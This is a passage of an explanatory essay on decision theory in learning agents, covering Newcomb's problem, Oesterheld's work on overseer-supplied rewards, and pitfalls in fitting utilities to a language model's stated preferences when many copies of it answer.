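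Some learners never settle. In one experiment, the agent played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose each move with the same probabilities as the agent. A win was worth 1 to the agent, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In all five runs of one common algorithm, the agent favoured one move for a while and then another, and the cycles grew longer as it played. An observer with a short record might see almost nothing but rock and conclude that the agent preferred rock.

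The theorem does not cover policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In the simple Newcomb example, the most basic one would also end up two-boxing, because it makes an action more likely whenever that action currently earns more than the alternative. It isn't clear how far this extends to more complicated environments.

### When an overseer supplies the reward

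Many agents receive their rewards from an overseer who judges what they have done. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, points out that the agent uses one decision theory to maximise its reward, and the overseer may use a different one to calculate that reward.

In Oesterheld's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 90% of the time. If the overseer sees how much money the agent has won and rewards it accordingly, the agent's own decision theory determines what it does. If the overseer instead sees only which boxes the agent took, it has to estimate the winnings and base the reward on that estimate. An overseer that uses EDT awards 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing. The agent's choice directly causes this reward, so even a CDT agent takes one box. An overseer that uses CDT always awards 1,000 more for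 two-boxing, so even an EDT agent takes both.

| Basis of the reward | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| The money won | Two-boxes | One-boxes |
| The act, valued as in EDT | One-boxes | One-boxes |
| The act, valued as in CDT | Two-boxes | Two-boxes |

The middle row makes an explanation that seemed far-fetched before more plausible, namely that the agent follows CDT and gets a bonus for one-boxing that depends on the predictor's accuracy. An EDT overseer who sees only the act would produce exactly that agent. Knowing how an agent was trained therefore gives an observer evidence that the agent's choices alone don't provide. The observer could also tell the agent that this time its reward will depend on the money it actually wins. A CDT agent that believed this would switch to two-boxing, while an EDT agent would keep one-boxing.

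Oesterheld assumes that the agent already has a correct model of its situation and maximises reward. He leaves open which decision theory describes existing learning algorithms.

### Asking a language model

Developers train language models partly on rewards from human or model raters, which often judge a response without seeing its consequences. Oesterheld's argument suggests that such a model might pick up its raters' views about Newcomb's problem, whatever decision rule it uses to earn reward. Its training data also includes much of what people have written about the problem, so when it answers "one box" it may be repeating an argument that it would not act on.

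An observer can avoid Newcomb's problem by asking the model which outcome it prefers in many different pairs, then fitting utilities to the answers. The usual method assumes that the model is more likely to pick the better outcome when the gap in utility is larger, much as in Boltzmann rationality. The fit doesn't assume CDT or EDT, because comparing two outcomes is like comparing two pieces of news, and CDT and EDT agents rank news in the same way. For the same reason, the fit can't show which theory the model follows. If the observer adds lotteries with stated probabilities, the fit also assumes expected utility and act-state independence.

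Independence is a less safe assumption for a language model than for a person, because many copies of the model may be answering the same question. Oesterheld notes that successful software usually has many copies. For example, 10,000 copies might each choose between 1 unit of some good for certain and a gamble that pays 2.2 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. A single toss settles all the gambles, and every copy's utility is the square root of the total the copies receive.

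A copy that follows EDT and expects the others to choose as it does compares 10,000 units for certain with an even chance of 22,000 or nothing. Under the square-root utility function, the certain total has a utility of 100 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 74, so the copy takes the certain unit. A copy that follows CDT holds the other answers fixed. If it expects the others to take the certain unit, its own choice barely changes the total. Its utility is nearly linear over so small a range, so it takes the gamble, which has an expected value of 1.1 units. An observer who treated each answer as a separate choice would conclude that the EDT copy was more risk-averse than the CDT copy, although their utility functions are the same. Telling the model that a separate toss will settle each copy's gamble would remove this difference, provided the model believed it.
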